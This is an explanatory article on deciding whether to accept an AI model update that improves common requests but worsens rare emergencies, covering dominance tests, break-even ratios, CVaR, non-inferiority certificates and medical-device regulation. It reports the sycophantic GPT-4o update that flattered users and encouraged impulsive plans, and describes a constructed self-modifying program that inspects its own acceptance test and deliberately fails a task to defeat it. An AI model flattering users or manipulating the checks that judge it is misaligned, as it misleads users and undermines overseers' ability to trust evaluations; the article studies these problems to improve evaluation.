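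| Ranking method | Rank of Flan-T5 among 12 models |
|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 6th |
| First-order dominance | 11th |
| Second-order dominance | 12th |

Flan-T5 won often enough to reach the middle of the ranking by win rate, but its bad answers were unusually bad. When ChatGPT graded the answers instead, Flan-T5 again came 11th or 12th by dominance. The study is good evidence that win rates can fail to reveal severe failures, but it doesn't show that a plain average would have missed them, because Nitsure and colleagues did not include a ranking by average alone.

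In the worked example, stochastic dominance adds nothing to a comparison of overall success rates if every success scores 1 and every failure scores 0, because the success rate then determines the whole distribution. The old version scores 0 on 10.485% of requests and the new version on 8.62%, so the new version dominates at first order, and therefore also at second order. It passes both tests despite the 35-point loss in emergencies. Pareto dominance compares the versions scenario by scenario, but stochastic dominance pools the scores from all scenarios, so a failure in an emergency counts the same as a failure on a question about a film.

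Emergency failures need their own score to change the result of the comparison. Suppose each one scores −20, which is 21 points below a success, while an ordinary failure is 1 point below. In a million requests, the old version has 50 emergency failures and the new version has 400.

| Worst-scoring requests | Old version's average | New version's average |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 0.04% | −2.5 | −20 |
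| Worst 1% | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Worst 10% | −0.01 | 0.058 |
| All requests | 0.894 | 0.906 |

The old version has the better average for every share from just above 0.005% up to about 9.3%, and the new version has the better average for every larger share, so neither dominates at second order. Someone who cares only about the overall average would choose the new version, but someone averse enough to very bad outcomes would choose the old one.

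The new version would fail to dominate even if an emergency failure scored −0.01 instead of −20. It would still produce the worst possible outcome eight times as often, so its average over the worst 0.04% of requests would still be lower. Second-order dominance is therefore a very strict test for an update that makes the worst outcome more common.

Nitsure and colleagues also use a relaxed test, "almost" dominance, which tolerates small violations and can remove that strictness altogether. For each share of the worst requests, they multiply each version's average score on those requests by the share, then square the difference between the two results. The violation ratio is the fraction of the total squared difference that comes from shares where the supposedly dominant version is behind. In the example with a score of −20, the new version's ratio is about 3.4%. It would pass, since the strictest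 tolerance in the IBM study was 8%.

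## Weighing common gains against rare losses

If neither version is better in every scenario, someone has to decide how many ordinary successes are worth one success in an emergency. The standard method is to multiply each scenario's frequency by its stakes and add up the results. Other rules give bad outcomes extra weight, and the strictest uses only the worst scenario.

### The break-even ratio

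Suppose an ordinary failure costs 1 and a failed emergency costs *k*. The expected cost of a version is

expected cost = sum over scenarios of frequency × failure rate × stakes

In a million requests, the old version has 104,800 ordinary failures and 50 failed emergencies, so it costs 104,800 + 50*k*. The new version costs 85,800 + 400*k*. The two costs are equal when 350*k* = 19,000, which gives

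break-even ratio = (frequency of common scenario × gain) ÷ (frequency of rare scenario × loss) = 19,000 ÷ 350 ≈ 54

By this rule, the new version is better only if a failed emergency is less than 54 times as bad as an ordinary failure. If it is 10 times as bad (*k* = 10), the new version prevents the equivalent of 15,500 ordinary failures per million requests, and at *k* = 100 it adds the equivalent of 16,000. People who disagree about how bad a failed emergency is can still agree on which version is better if their estimates of *k* are all below 54 or all above it.

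### Putting a number on the stakes

A rough calculation is often enough. Suppose a bad everyday answer wastes five minutes, and one in 1,000 bad emergency answers causes a death that shortens the patient's life by 40 years. Forty years is about 21 million minutes, so a bad emergency answer loses 21,000 minutes on average, 4,200 times as many as a bad everyday answer. If the everyday answer wasted an hour instead, the ratio would still be 350. With five wasted minutes, the ratio would fall below 54 only if fewer than one in about 77,000 bad emergency answers caused a death. These inputs are invented, but they suggest that 54 is a low threshold for life-threatening situations.

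The one in 1,000 has to be the extra risk that the bad answer creates. A patient who ignores the advice and calls an ambulance anyway loses nothing. The extra risk also depends on what the answer is compared with. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI advice on cases that doctors had referred to specialists. Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, while doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37%. Even the worst model was better than no advice, but someone judging an update should compare the new version with the old one.

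Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a test of voice assistants, weights threats to life at 10 and minor service problems at 1. *HALF* (2025), a fairness test, weights mild, moderate and severe areas of use 1:2:3, and moves translation into the severe group when the text is a medical consent form or an asylum application. Anyone who used one of these top weights (24, 10 or 3) as *k* would accept the new version.

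That would be a mistake, because Wu and colleagues chose these weights to keep the ranking of models stable. They searched a grid of possible weights for a region where the ranking hardly changed, then took the lowest weights that were stable enough. This shows that the ranking is robust, but not that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Even their mild harms are medical, and probably worse than a wrong release date for a film.

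Economists usually measure value in money. *GDPval* (2025) is a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, which its creators chose largely by total wages. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, value each of 220 GDPval tasks as

value = hours an expert took × median hourly wage in the occupation

An AI system is credited with a task's full value if a judge finds its work at least as good as the expert's, and with nothing otherwise. Zeinali and colleagues then weight occupations by their sector's share of GDP and their share of the sector's jobs. They leave wages out of these weights because wages already affect each task's value and would otherwise be counted twice. *AlphaEval* (2026) adds a multiplier for employment costs, 1.3 in the United States and 1.45 in China, and uses a range of wages, so each task's value is also a range.

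Wages measure what an answer costs to produce, which can be very different from the harm a wrong answer does. If a doctor on $120 an hour needs three minutes to recognise an emergency, the advice is valued at $6. An everyday question that takes an office worker on $30 an hour five minutes is valued at $2.50. The emergency advice is worth 2.4 times as much, so a wage-based score would favour the new version. It would also treat dangerous advice as no worse than useless advice, since both are valued at zero. Wage-based values suit decisions about office work, where a failure mostly means that somebody has to redo the task.

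Using a single value of *k* also means assuming that both versions' failures are equally severe on average. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) graded the answers of 21 models on a severity scale from 0 to 4. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were both wrong 58.6% of the time. But in curves fitted to the more severe errors, each extra point of severity made errors about 13 times rarer for Ministral and only 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek. The fitted slopes are fragile, since they barely correlated with a direct measure of how many errors were severe, and merging the nine severity levels into seven changed much of the ranking. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) found similar problems in toxicity tests, where a naive analysis would have produced three kinds of false positive. Counting each version's severe failures is safer than fitting a curve to them.

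### Rules that give bad outcomes more weight

The worst-scenario rule, or maximin, scores a version by its lowest success rate:

score = smallest of *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ

The rule keeps the old version, but it doesn't reliably protect emergencies. If the new version had succeeded in 80% of emergencies, the two versions would have tied, because the success rate on specialist questions was already 80%. The rule also ignores how often each situation occurs. If writing limericks in Latin had the lowest success rate, the rule would reject an update that reduced that rate from 55% to 54%, even if the update made every emergency answer correct.

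Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is less extreme:

CVaR = average cost of the requests in the worst share *a*

Second-order dominance, which Nitsure and colleagues use, compares the models' average results over the worst share of cases, for every possible share. A CVaR rule uses only one share, often the worst 5%, so which model comes out better can depend on the share chosen.

| Worst share of requests counted | Break-even ratio |
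|---|---|
| 5% | 1 |
| 9% | 12 |
| 10% | 40 |
| 10.5% or more | 54 |

Both versions fail on more than 5% of requests, so the worst 5% consists entirely of failures. The 19,000 everyday failures that the new version avoids therefore don't affect the result, and the rule rejects the update if a failed emergency is even slightly worse than an ordinary failure. If the chosen share of worst cases is larger than both failure rates, CVaR leads to the same decision as expected cost. A developer who uses CVaR should therefore compare the chosen share with the overall failure rate.

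*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) applied CVaR to 11 language models. AI judges scored each model's answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts for bias, unfairness, unethical content and unreliable claims, and the researchers averaged the worst 5%. The paper argues that ordinary averages hide large differences in severe failures, but its main results support this only weakly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower average risk than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher CVaR (3.78 against 3.50). The other nine models rank in the same order by either measure. Severe failures could still differ more between two versions of one model, especially if an update targets common requests.

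Generalised means combine the scenarios' success rates and penalise low ones:

score = (*w*₁*p*₁^*q* + *w*₂*p*₂^*q* + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ^*q*)^(1/*q*)

With *q* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *q* falls, low success rates count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *q* approaches 0 and the lowest success rate as *q* goes to minus infinity.

| Exponent *q* | Old, equal weights | New, equal weights | Old, weighted by use | New, weighted by use |
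|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 88.3% | 77.3% | 89.5% | 91.4% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 88.1% | 76.2% | 89.5% | 91.3% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 87.9% | 74.9% | 89.5% | 91.3% |
| Minus infinity (lowest) | 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% |

The weights matter far more than the exponent here. With equal weights, the old version scores higher even on the ordinary average. With weights based on use, the old version scores higher only if *q* is below about −13.6, because penalizing low scores has little effect when the scenario has a weight of 0.1%.

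In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that the ten-ability score for artificial general intelligence is an average, so excellent mathematics can make up for having no long-term memory. Fourati proposes averaging the generalised mean over all exponents from −1 to 1 instead, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

The size of the drop depends partly on what number replaces a score of zero. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories, which would make its geometric mean zero. Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing the zero with 1% instead would raise it to about 40%. Geometric means work best when no score is close to zero. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) also reports that its ranking of countries was most sensitive to the use of geometric averages, particularly with equal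 weights.

A floor is a minimum success rate for a scenario. The rule is

choose the version with the lowest expected cost among those with *p*ᵢ ≥ *c*ᵢ in every scenario

where *c*ᵢ is the floor for scenario *i*. With a floor of 90% for emergencies, only the old version qualifies. With a floor of 55%, both qualify and the stakes decide. Abhishek and colleagues propose a similar limit for CVaR, which excludes any model above it regardless of its average.

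A developer can set a floor for emergencies without setting one for limericks, and can use outside evidence to help choose it, such as how often a telephone nurse recognises the same emergencies. The weakness of floors is their sharp cut-off. If the floor is 90%, a version that scores 89.9% fails and one that scores 90.1% passes, even if the first is much better at everything else. A floor also allows any drop that stays above it, whereas a non-inferiority margin limits how far the new version can fall below the old one.

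### Whether small gains can add up to outweigh a grave loss

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both asked what people would choose if they did not know who they would turn out to be. Harsanyi assumed an equal chance of being anyone and concluded that people would choose the highest average welfare. Rawls argued that they would focus on how the worst off fare.

In the worked example, Harsanyi's chooser is equally likely to have sent any of the million requests. The new version raises this person's chance of a good everyday answer by 1.9 percentage points and lowers the chance of a good emergency answer by 0.035 points. The break-even ratio is still 54, so Harsanyi's argument alone isn't a reason to choose the new version. If a failure in an emergency is 350 times as bad as an ordinary failure, this chooser keeps the old version, even without any special concern for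 the worst off.

Harsanyi's 1975 critique of Rawls, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argues that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Buchak's *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017) gives the example of someone who always stays at home because driving might cause an accident. That person's preferences are consistent but, in Buchak's view, unreasonable.

Rawls has a partial defence, because his theory concerns a society's basic institutions and people's prospects in life, not single answers from a chatbot. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, adds that the two men disagreed about moral ideals rather than the mathematics of choice. Rawls left out probabilities to model autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi included them to model impersonal concern for everyone, so better data on how often emergencies occur would not settle their disagreement.

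Buchak defends a position between the two, in which everyone counts but the worse off count for more. List the possible outcomes from worst to best with values *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃ and so on, and let *P*ⱼ be the chance of getting at least *u*ⱼ. The value of the gamble is

*u*₁ + *r*(*P*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*P*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

The function *r* represents a person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*P*) = *P*, the result is the expected value. If *r*(*P*) = *P*², unlikely improvements count for less. Buchak's example is a job at a start-up with a 20% chance of an outcome worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected value is 4.01, slightly better than a secure job worth 4. With *r*(*P*) = *P*², the start-up job is worth 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10, so the cautious person keeps the secure job.

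For the two versions of the model, *r*(*P*) = *P*² lowers the break-even ratio only from 54 to 49. Ordinary failures are among the worst tenth or so of outcomes, so they receive nearly as much extra weight as failed emergencies. Even *r*(*P*) = *P*¹⁰, which represents extreme caution, lowers the ratio only to 23. So anyone who accepts Buchak's view still needs to estimate the stakes.

Some philosophers reject the view. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) argues that, when outcomes are uncertain, Buchak's method can recommend choices that every rational person affected would reject. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* finds the argument for maximin unconvincing, but notes that total welfare is only one of many quantities that morality might tell us to maximise.

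A thought experiment in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, more directly challenges adding up gains and losses. Equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on a worker called Jones, who is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and waiting until it ends would leave him in pain for an hour. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones immediately, however many people are watching. He compares complaints one at a time instead of adding them together, and each viewer's complaint about missing part of the match is trivial beside Jones's.

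On this view, the worked example has no break-even ratio. If the loss to a patient is grave and the gain to each everyday user is trivial, neither 19,000 nor 19 million better answers about films would justify that loss.

The usual reply to Scanlon's case is that Jones is certainly suffering, whereas an update changes risks. Television broadcasting exposes engineers to some risk of a fatal accident for the sake of entertainment, and few people think it should stop. If small benefits could never justify a small risk of grave harm, almost no activity would be permissible. But the new version raises the chance of a bad answer in an emergency from 5% to 40%, which is a large risk for a patient already in danger. Scanlon's case therefore has more force if we judge the update from the position of a patient in an emergency than from that of a user who may never have one.

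It also matters who has the emergencies. Suppose everyone sends 1,000 requests a year in the same mix. On average, each person gets 19 more good everyday answers and 0.35 fewer good emergency answers, so the gains and losses fall on the same people. Now suppose 1% of users, perhaps those with severe asthma, send all the emergency requests. Emergencies make up a tenth of these users' requests. If the rest are everyday questions, these users have a break-even ratio of about 0.5, like the symptom-checking service described earlier. They are worse off overall even if a failed emergency answer is no worse than a wrong film date, while everyone else only gains. The average over all users is the same in both cases, so the developer should also calculate the expected net effect on any group likely to bear most of the losses.

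### Reporting the verdict as a range

Developers rarely know frequencies or stakes precisely, so reporting a single net benefit overstates their certainty. A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation across the plausible values. The table below gives the net benefit in ordinary failures avoided per million requests, and positive numbers favour the new version. When the share of emergencies changes, the share of everyday questions changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

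| Frequency of emergencies | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | +18,668 | +15,518 | −15,982 | 543 |
| 0.1% | +15,500 | −16,000 | −331,000 | 54 |
| 1% | −16,180 | −331,180 | −3,481,180 | 5.4 |

For rare emergencies, whether the new version is better depends almost entirely on their frequency multiplied by their stakes. It is better when that product is below about 0.054. If the frequency and the stakes are each uncertain by a factor of ten, the product is uncertain by a factor of 100.

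Errors in the measured success rates also affect the break-even ratio. In the earlier test with 200 emergency items, the 35-point loss had a margin of error of about 7 points, which puts the ratio between 45 and 68. A test of 1,000 everyday questions could measure the 2-point gain to within about 1.5 points, for a ratio between 14 and 95. The gain is therefore the larger source of uncertainty, so adding everyday questions would narrow the range faster than adding emergency items.

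Several recent benchmarks report how their rankings change under different weights. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on running a shop, ranked seven models under three sets of weights. The top four and last places stayed the same, but GPT-5.6 Sol overtook Gemini 3.8 Flash when reliability counted for more. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) tried 10,000 random weightings of six benchmarks on a leaderboard of 4,576 models. The top model changed in 38% of them, but in only 12% when the weights stayed close to equal. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), dropping either of two component tests reversed the order of two models with similar scores.

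Changing the severity weights can leave the ranking of methods almost the same but change the results substantially. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) studied AI answers to questions about medical images and measured what share of the work a model could handle while keeping its error rate below a limit. Weighting low, moderate and high harms 1:3:9 instead of equally hardly changed the ranking of methods, but on one dataset it roughly halved that share. The definition of a failure can matter more than the weights. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, replacing the severity weights of 10, 5, 4, 2 and 1 with 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 left the ranking unchanged, but changing whether inaction counted as an error reordered the middle of the ranking. For medical advice, a developer should therefore decide early whether a vague answer that leaves out "call an ambulance" is a failure.

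The range of weights should be as wide as the real uncertainty. If emergencies make up 0.1% of requests, the new version wins at every value of *k* from 1 to 24, so trying only those values would make it look like a safe choice. But if the developer thinks that emergencies make up between 0.03% and 0.3% of requests and that a failed one is as bad as 350 to 4,200 ordinary failures, the product of these two numbers is at least 0.0003 × 350 = 0.105. The old version then has the lower expected harm throughout the range.

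When the range includes the break-even point, the developer can average over it, but should use the mean of the stakes, not their most likely value. If *k* is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000, its mean is 505. At a frequency of 0.1%, the old version then has the lower expected loss by a wide margin, even though the new version has a 50% chance of being better. A useful report gives the average, that probability, the success rates, and the assumed frequencies and stakes, so that a hospital with more emergencies can repeat the calculation for its own patients.

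## Deciding whether to accept the new version

In the worked example, a developer could defend either version by choosing suitable weights or stakes. A developer who sets the decision rule after seeing the results can therefore choose which version wins. Writing the rule down before testing prevents this. The rule should specify which scenarios count, how large a loss is tolerable in each, which old version is the baseline, and what happens if the evidence is unclear.

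### Accepting any rise in the score

The simplest rule is to accept a new version whenever its test score goes up. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured how often this rule goes wrong for small models that classify rows of a table. In each trial, a program considered many changes to a model, typically 173, such as moving its decision threshold or combining it with other models. The program picked the change with the highest validation score, and Sunaryono then checked it on separate data. An accepted update counted as a false improvement if it did no better than the old model on the separate data. On 11 datasets not used to develop the paper's method, 19.1% of the updates accepted under the simple rule were false improvements.

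Small gains were the least reliable. Across five datasets, 38% to 64% of accepted updates with a measured gain of half a point or less were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those with a measured gain of more than two points.

Picking the best of many candidates makes this problem worse. Suppose a developer tests 20 variants that are all as good as the old version, and measures each one's gain with independent errors and a standard error of 0.5 points. The highest-scoring variant will appear to gain about 0.9 points on average.

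BRIDGE, the acceptance test that Sunaryono proposes, separates the data that choose an update from the data that judge it:

1. Split the validation data into three parts.
2. Choose the best change on two parts and test it on the third, then repeat so that each part serves once as the test.
3. Pool the test results and resample them 20,000 times.
4. Accept the update only if the gain exceeds half a point in at least 95% of the resamples.

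This reduced false improvements on the 11 datasets from 19.1% to 1.1%. Much of the benefit comes from the separation alone. Reserving a third or half of the validation data for the final judgement gave rates of 1.3% and 3.2%, respectively, though these simpler rules accepted fewer updates. Among updates with a real gain above half a point, BRIDGE accepted only 34% to 80% as many as the naive rule did, depending on the collection.

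BRIDGE checks only the measure its user chooses. In Sunaryono's medical tests, one correctly flagged patient counted as much as four false alarms, and none of the 1,199 accepted updates was a false improvement by that measure. Per 1,000 patients, the updated models flagged 386 people instead of 98, with 91 more correct flags and 197 more false alarms. That is a gain under the four-to-one weighting, but a clinic that can't see 288 extra patients might prefer the old model. Similarly, if the measure were overall success, BRIDGE would accept the new version in the worked example, given enough test requests, because the gain of 1.865 points is well above the half-point threshold and the rule has no separate test for emergencies.

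### Tolerating small losses

A rule can protect emergencies by giving them their own limit. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, define an acceptable update as one that satisfies two conditions:

new *p*ᵢ ≥ old *p*ᵢ − *ε*ᵢ for every measure *i*, and new *p*ᵢ > old *p*ᵢ for at least one

Here *p*ᵢ is the result on measure *i*, and *ε*ᵢ is its non-inferiority margin, the largest loss the rule allows. If every margin is zero, the rule is the same as dominance, which few real updates achieve. Small positive margins allow an update that improves one scenario and loses almost nothing elsewhere. The new version in the worked example would still fail unless the margin for emergencies were at least 35 points.

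The stakes give an upper limit for that margin. Per million requests, the new version avoids 19,000 everyday failures, and there are 1,000 emergencies. If a failed emergency is *k* times as bad as an ordinary failure, the everyday gain covers a loss in emergencies of at most

19,000 ÷ (1,000 × *k*) = 19 ÷ *k*

| Failed emergency compared with an ordinary failure (*k*) | Largest loss in emergencies that the everyday gain covers |
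|---|---|
| 54 times as bad | 35 points |
| 350 times as bad | 5.4 points |
| 1,000 times as bad | 1.9 points |
| 4,200 times as bad | 0.5 points |

The gains and losses cancel at these limits, so a sensible margin is below them. A developer who sets the margin before testing doesn't yet know the everyday gain, but can instead use the smallest gain that would make the update worth releasing.

### Certifying every scenario

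Test results are noisy, so the rule also has to say what counts as staying within the margin. Some developers accept an update if the test detects no excessive loss. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, contrast this with a certificate, which requires the test to rule out an excessive loss. At the 5% level, the two conditions are

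no detected harm: measured change + 1.645 × standard error ≥ −margin

certificate: measured change − 1.645 × standard error ≥ −margin

Suppose the margin for emergencies is five points. The old version succeeds in 190 of 200 emergencies, and a gentler update than the one in the worked example succeeds in 186 of another 200. The measured loss is 2 points with a standard error of about 2.4, so the true loss could plausibly be as large as 5.9 points. The update passes the no-detected-harm rule but doesn't earn a certificate, because 5.9 points exceeds the margin. More test cases might show whether the true loss is within the margin, and until then a developer who requires a certificate keeps the old version.

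The no-detected-harm rule perversely makes an update easier to release when the test is weaker. With the same five-point margin and only five emergencies per version, a test would miss even the 35-point loss about three-quarters of the time, so a developer using this rule would usually release the update.

Testing more scenarios produces more false alarms. If an update changes nothing in 200 scenarios, testing each one for a loss at the 5% level will still produce ten false alarms on average. A developer who rejected every update with at least one alarm would reject almost all harmless ones. The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of scenarios, but this makes real losses harder to detect.

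Zhang and colleagues simulated the consequences with 32 scenarios of 512 test items each. One scenario got worse by 2.2 points, just beyond the margin of 2, and the others improved. The corrected no-detected-harm rule released the harmful version in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for the certificate. The loss exceeded the margin by only 0.2 points, so these rates make the practical damage look larger than it is, but they show how little protection the corrected rule gives.

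Certifying the whole version requires it to pass in every scenario, so the test needs no correction for the number of scenarios. A harmful version can be released only if the test wrongly clears a scenario that got too much worse, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many other scenarios are on the list. The drawback is that harmless versions must also pass in every scenario, so they can be wrongly rejected. If a harmless version had an independent 95% chance of passing in each of 200 scenarios, it would pass all of them only about once in 28,500 attempts.

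More test items reduce this problem. Under Zhang and colleagues' cautious general formula, about 7,200 items are enough to give an unchanged version an 80% chance of passing a single scenario with a five-point margin. For the same chance of passing all scenarios when there are 200, the formula requires about 15,200 items in each, or about three million in total. Tests that account for how rarely the two versions' results differ would need fewer.

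Requiring certificates blocks nearly every update when tests are small. Zhang and colleagues also trained small models to read handwritten digits and tested them on 35 to 37 images per digit, with a three-point margin. None of the proposed updates passed, including a set that raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.7%. So for a general-purpose model, it makes sense to require certificates only for a short list of serious scenarios and to use the others for screening, with a fresh test wherever screening flags a possible problem.

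The significance threshold does need to be corrected for the number of candidate versions tested. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates on the same number of items each and released any that passed at the 5% level, they released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the threshold by 100, to 0.05%, cut this to 3.0%. A developer who repairs a rejected version and retests it until it passes faces the same risk, so each new attempt needs fresh items and its own share of the total permitted error rate.

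Certificates can require less grading when the task has a fixed set of answers. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) points out that if two versions give the same answer to an item, success on that item does not change, whatever the right answer is. People therefore need to grade only the disagreements. If the versions disagree on a smaller share of requests than the margin, nobody needs to grade anything. In Balachandran's tests, 56% of harmless updates received a certificate this way. The method could suit a model that sorts patients into levels of urgency, but the theory does not cover open-ended answers that a judge has to grade.

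### Gradual decline through repeated approval

Even a strict margin can allow a large loss over many updates. Suppose the margin is one point, and each of ten updates lowers the success rate in emergencies by one point while improving something else. Every update passes when compared with the previous version, but success in emergencies falls from 95% to 85%, so the failure rate triples. Feng and colleagues call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last.

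They simulated a medical classifier with a five-point margin on both sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). In one simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other. The measure that lost alternated from one update to the next, so every two consecutive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table gives the final sensitivity, averaged over 50 runs. Specificity was similar.

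| Approval rule | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the current version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update only with the current version allowed the steady decline, because the standard fell with each approval. Comparing it with the original version prevented that but allowed later updates to lose improvements made since. Requiring an update to be acceptable against every approved version avoided both problems but slowed progress. When each proposal was a real four-point improvement, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3% under this rule and 77.1% when updates were compared only with the current version.

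These simulations mostly assumed that patients and diseases stayed the same. When the better version changed from one period to the next, the strict rule also approved bad updates. Such changes are common for general-purpose models.

The baseline matters for real updates too. GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm results, for example, are a gain or a loss depending on which release of GPT-5.5 Instant is the baseline. For a grave scenario, a developer can limit how far a new version may score below the best version approved so far. The developer should rerun that older version on the current test, because its earlier high score may have been partly luck or may have come from easier items.

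### US rules for planned changes to medical AI

American medical regulation already allows developers to settle some acceptance rules in advance. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only "locked" algorithms and reviewed each later change separately (Feng et al., 2019). The current rules are in the FDA's final guidance of August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. A manufacturer can now submit a plan for future changes along with the device (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the changes it covers don't need new marketing applications, though some other modifications still do.

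Such plans suit a device with a defined job better than a model that accepts any question. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers it impractical to test every possible input. It is exploring an assessment modelled on how clinicians are trained, with benchmark tests followed by evidence from real or realistic clinical conditions. The agency also asks how to weigh advice that is too urgent against advice that is not urgent enough.

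A manufacturer that builds its product on another company's model may not control all the changes to that product. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that monitoring after release may have to include the underlying model. The FDA discussion paper it covers creates no new requirements. The agency took comments until 19 October and intends to follow the paper with formal guidance.

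### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI was deciding whether to release the sycophantic GPT-4o update, its measurements conflicted with the judgment of some of its testers. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

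OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were about its tone and style, and they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn better ratings. Similar data thus helped shape and judge the update, much as in Sunaryono's experiments. The trial could show that people liked the answers, but not whether the answers were good for them. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

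OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception or unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release and to publish known limitations even for small updates.

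The case only partly fits the pattern of a common gain and a rare loss. Many users liked the answers, and the most serious harm probably fell on a smaller number, such as people whose anger or impulsive plans the model encouraged. But the flattery was widespread, and OpenAI doesn't state in its account how often serious harm occurred. Margins for each measured scenario would not have stopped the release, because none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. A rule requiring further testing whenever experts felt uneasy might have stopped it.

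### Regression checks in recent system cards

According to its recent system cards, which are public safety reports on new models, OpenAI has checked for regressions using difficult prompts, replays of recent conversations and online trials. Difficult prompts can reveal a loss that would be hard to notice in ordinary traffic, and replaying recent conversations helps estimate how often that loss would matter.

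The GPT-5.6 online trial detected no harm, but that alone does not establish that the new version is safe. Readers would also need to know how large an increase in harm the trial could have ruled out, particularly in conversations about self-harm, which may make up a small part of the traffic. To judge whether the drop on the difficult self-harm prompts was acceptable, they would need a margin set before the test.

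### Systems that modify themselves

Some AI systems propose changes to their own code, instructions or training, and an automated test decides which ones to keep. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved in October 2026 that no computable test can accept every true improvement and nothing else. They treat the old version, the new version and the test as computer programs. The proof has four steps:

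1. Suppose that a perfect test exists, and take an old version that fails a certain task.
2. Write a new version that first runs the test on itself to find out whether the test will accept it as a replacement.
3. If the test accepts it, the new version deliberately fails the task. If the test rejects it, the new version does the task correctly.
4. The test is therefore wrong either way. It has accepted a version that is no better or rejected one that is.

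A standard theorem about computation guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

The result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the test always finishes and works for every possible program, with no limit on how long the new version may run. It also assumes that "better" depends only on what a program does, and that at least one possible program is better than another. Letting the test make random choices doesn't help if it must still be right at least two-thirds of the time on every proposal. Keeping the test secret may stop a system from constructing a proposal that the test misjudges, but such a proposal still exists, so the test isn't perfect.

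Moser and colleagues do not conclude that self-improvement is impossible or that automated tests are useless. A test can avoid all false approvals by requiring a checkable proof that the new version is better, but it will then miss infinitely many real improvements. If developers limit the running time and the number of proposals, and define "improvement" as a higher score within the time limit, a test can find an improvement whenever the proposals include one and never approve anything else. The theorem doesn't cover tests that consult a person.

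Time limits create another blind spot, one closer to the problem of rare losses. Suppose a system can do ten tasks but takes too long on all of them, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and destroys the ability to do another. After five updates, the score has risen to 5, but the system can do only 5 tasks. Every update passed the test without cheating. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. Similarly, a developer whose routine tests leave out rare scenarios can run a fuller test at intervals.

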